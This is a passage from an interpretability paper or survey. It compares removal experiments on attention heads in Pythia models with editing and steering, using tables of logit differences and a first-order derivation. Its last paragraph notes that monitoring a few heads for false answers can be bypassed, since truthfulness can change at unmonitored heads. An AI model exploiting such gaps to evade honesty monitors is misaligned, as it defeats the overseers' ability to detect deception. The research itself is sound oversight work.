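Dahiya and Blondin studied a task in which a sentence introduces two people, for example Mary and John, then names John a second time as the giver of a drink and breaks off before the recipient. The model must complete it with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models rank the repeated name, "John", above "Mary", but they recover later. Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads responsible for the early error by replacing one head at a time and selecting those whose replacement helped. They confirmed the selection on separate prompts and then froze it. It contained 21 of the 144 heads in a 160-million-parameter model.

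To test the set, they replaced each head's output with its average over other prompts in which no name repeats. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It improved in all four models tested, by between 0.180 and 0.804. Compared with the best of the 200 matched head sets described in the section on controls, the selected heads produced a much larger gain in one model and a barely larger one in another.

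Dahiya and Blondin selected and tested the heads with the same kind of intervention, as is common in removal studies. They chose the heads whose replacement had helped on earlier prompts, but did not filter the controls this way. The selected heads' advantage over the controls therefore shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but not that the proposed mechanism is right. To test the mechanism, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the name information that the selected heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. The output of these heads shifted toward the substituted name, which is much better evidence that the heads copy names.

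They also tested what the content of a replacement contributes. In the 160-million-parameter model, they overwrote the residual stream at one word of the prompt across several early layers with either activations from a similar prompt or, as a control, random vectors of the same length. The table shows how the logit difference changed early in training, when the model did worst, and at the end of training.

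| Position and replacement | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name, similar prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention of the repeated name, random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name, random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The correct name, random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The word after the first mention, random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

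At the second mention, the random vector had almost exactly as large an effect as the activation from a similar prompt. The effect therefore came from destroying the original activation, not from inserting a different name. Without the random vector, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that the similar prompt supplied useful information.

The last row shows that a large effect is not enough to identify an important site. Overwriting the word after the first mention, which Dahiya and Blondin chose only as a control, did slightly more damage to the fully trained model than overwriting the second mention. The second mention stood out because its effect changed sign during training. Intervening on a random set of heads can also do great damage by chance, as one draw in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did.

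### Why removal and editing favor different places

Removal tests what a component contributes now, while editing and steering test what it could be made to contribute. Let $a_i$ be the current output of component $i$, and let $J_i$ contain the rates at which some score, such as the logit of the right answer, changes with each number in that output. To first order, removing the component changes the score by

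$$-J_i \cdot a_i$$

while adding the best possible vector of length $r$ to its output changes the score by

$$r\,\lVert J_i \rVert$$

The removal effect depends on the component's current output, and the best steering effect does not.

Suppose heads A and B both affect the score only through the first number of their output, and each unit of that number adds 1 to the score. Head A currently outputs (3, 0) and head B outputs (0, 3). Removing A lowers the score by 3, and removing B changes nothing, but adding −3 to the first number lowers the score by 3 at either head. A removal test would therefore identify A as essential and B as irrelevant, while a trained steering vector would work equally well at both. Random components are mostly like B for any particular task, so removing them does little, but steering through them can still succeed.

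The site matters again when the possible change is small or the later layers barely respond to it. If a third head affects the score at a rate of only 0.1, it needs a vector of length 30 for the same effect, which would probably disturb much else. This may be why most single heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment fell short, and why ROME fails in GPT-J's last layer. ROME's edit acts on the words that name the subject, and after the last layer's MLP block no attention head remains to carry the new information to the end of the prompt.

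Hase and colleagues tested removal and editing on the same facts. They repeated their analysis, but instead of causal tracing they set the MLP outputs of a few layers to zero and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared. This measure of what the model uses didn't predict edit success either. The language-neuron study mentions a similar contrast. Removing the neurons it identified does highly selective damage, but Mondal and colleagues (2025) reported negative results when they tried to use language-specific neurons to improve transfer between languages.

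The clearest example is the head that suppresses the repeated name in Dahiya and Blondin's fully trained 160-million-parameter model. At the point in training when the model did worst, this head gave the second mention less than 1 percent of its attention and did almost nothing to suppress the repeated name. A ranking by current contribution would have put it near the bottom, yet it was already a good place to change the model. When Dahiya and Blondin copied only the head's final weights into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35 percent of the way to its final value.

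Located components can therefore beat matched controls in a removal test and still be no better than random ones as places to edit or steer. Wang and Veitch point out that developers could rely on monitoring a few heads for signs of false answers only if those heads were the only place that controls truthfulness, or at least a necessary one. Their successful interventions at unrelated heads suggest that a model's truthfulness could change without involving the monitored heads.
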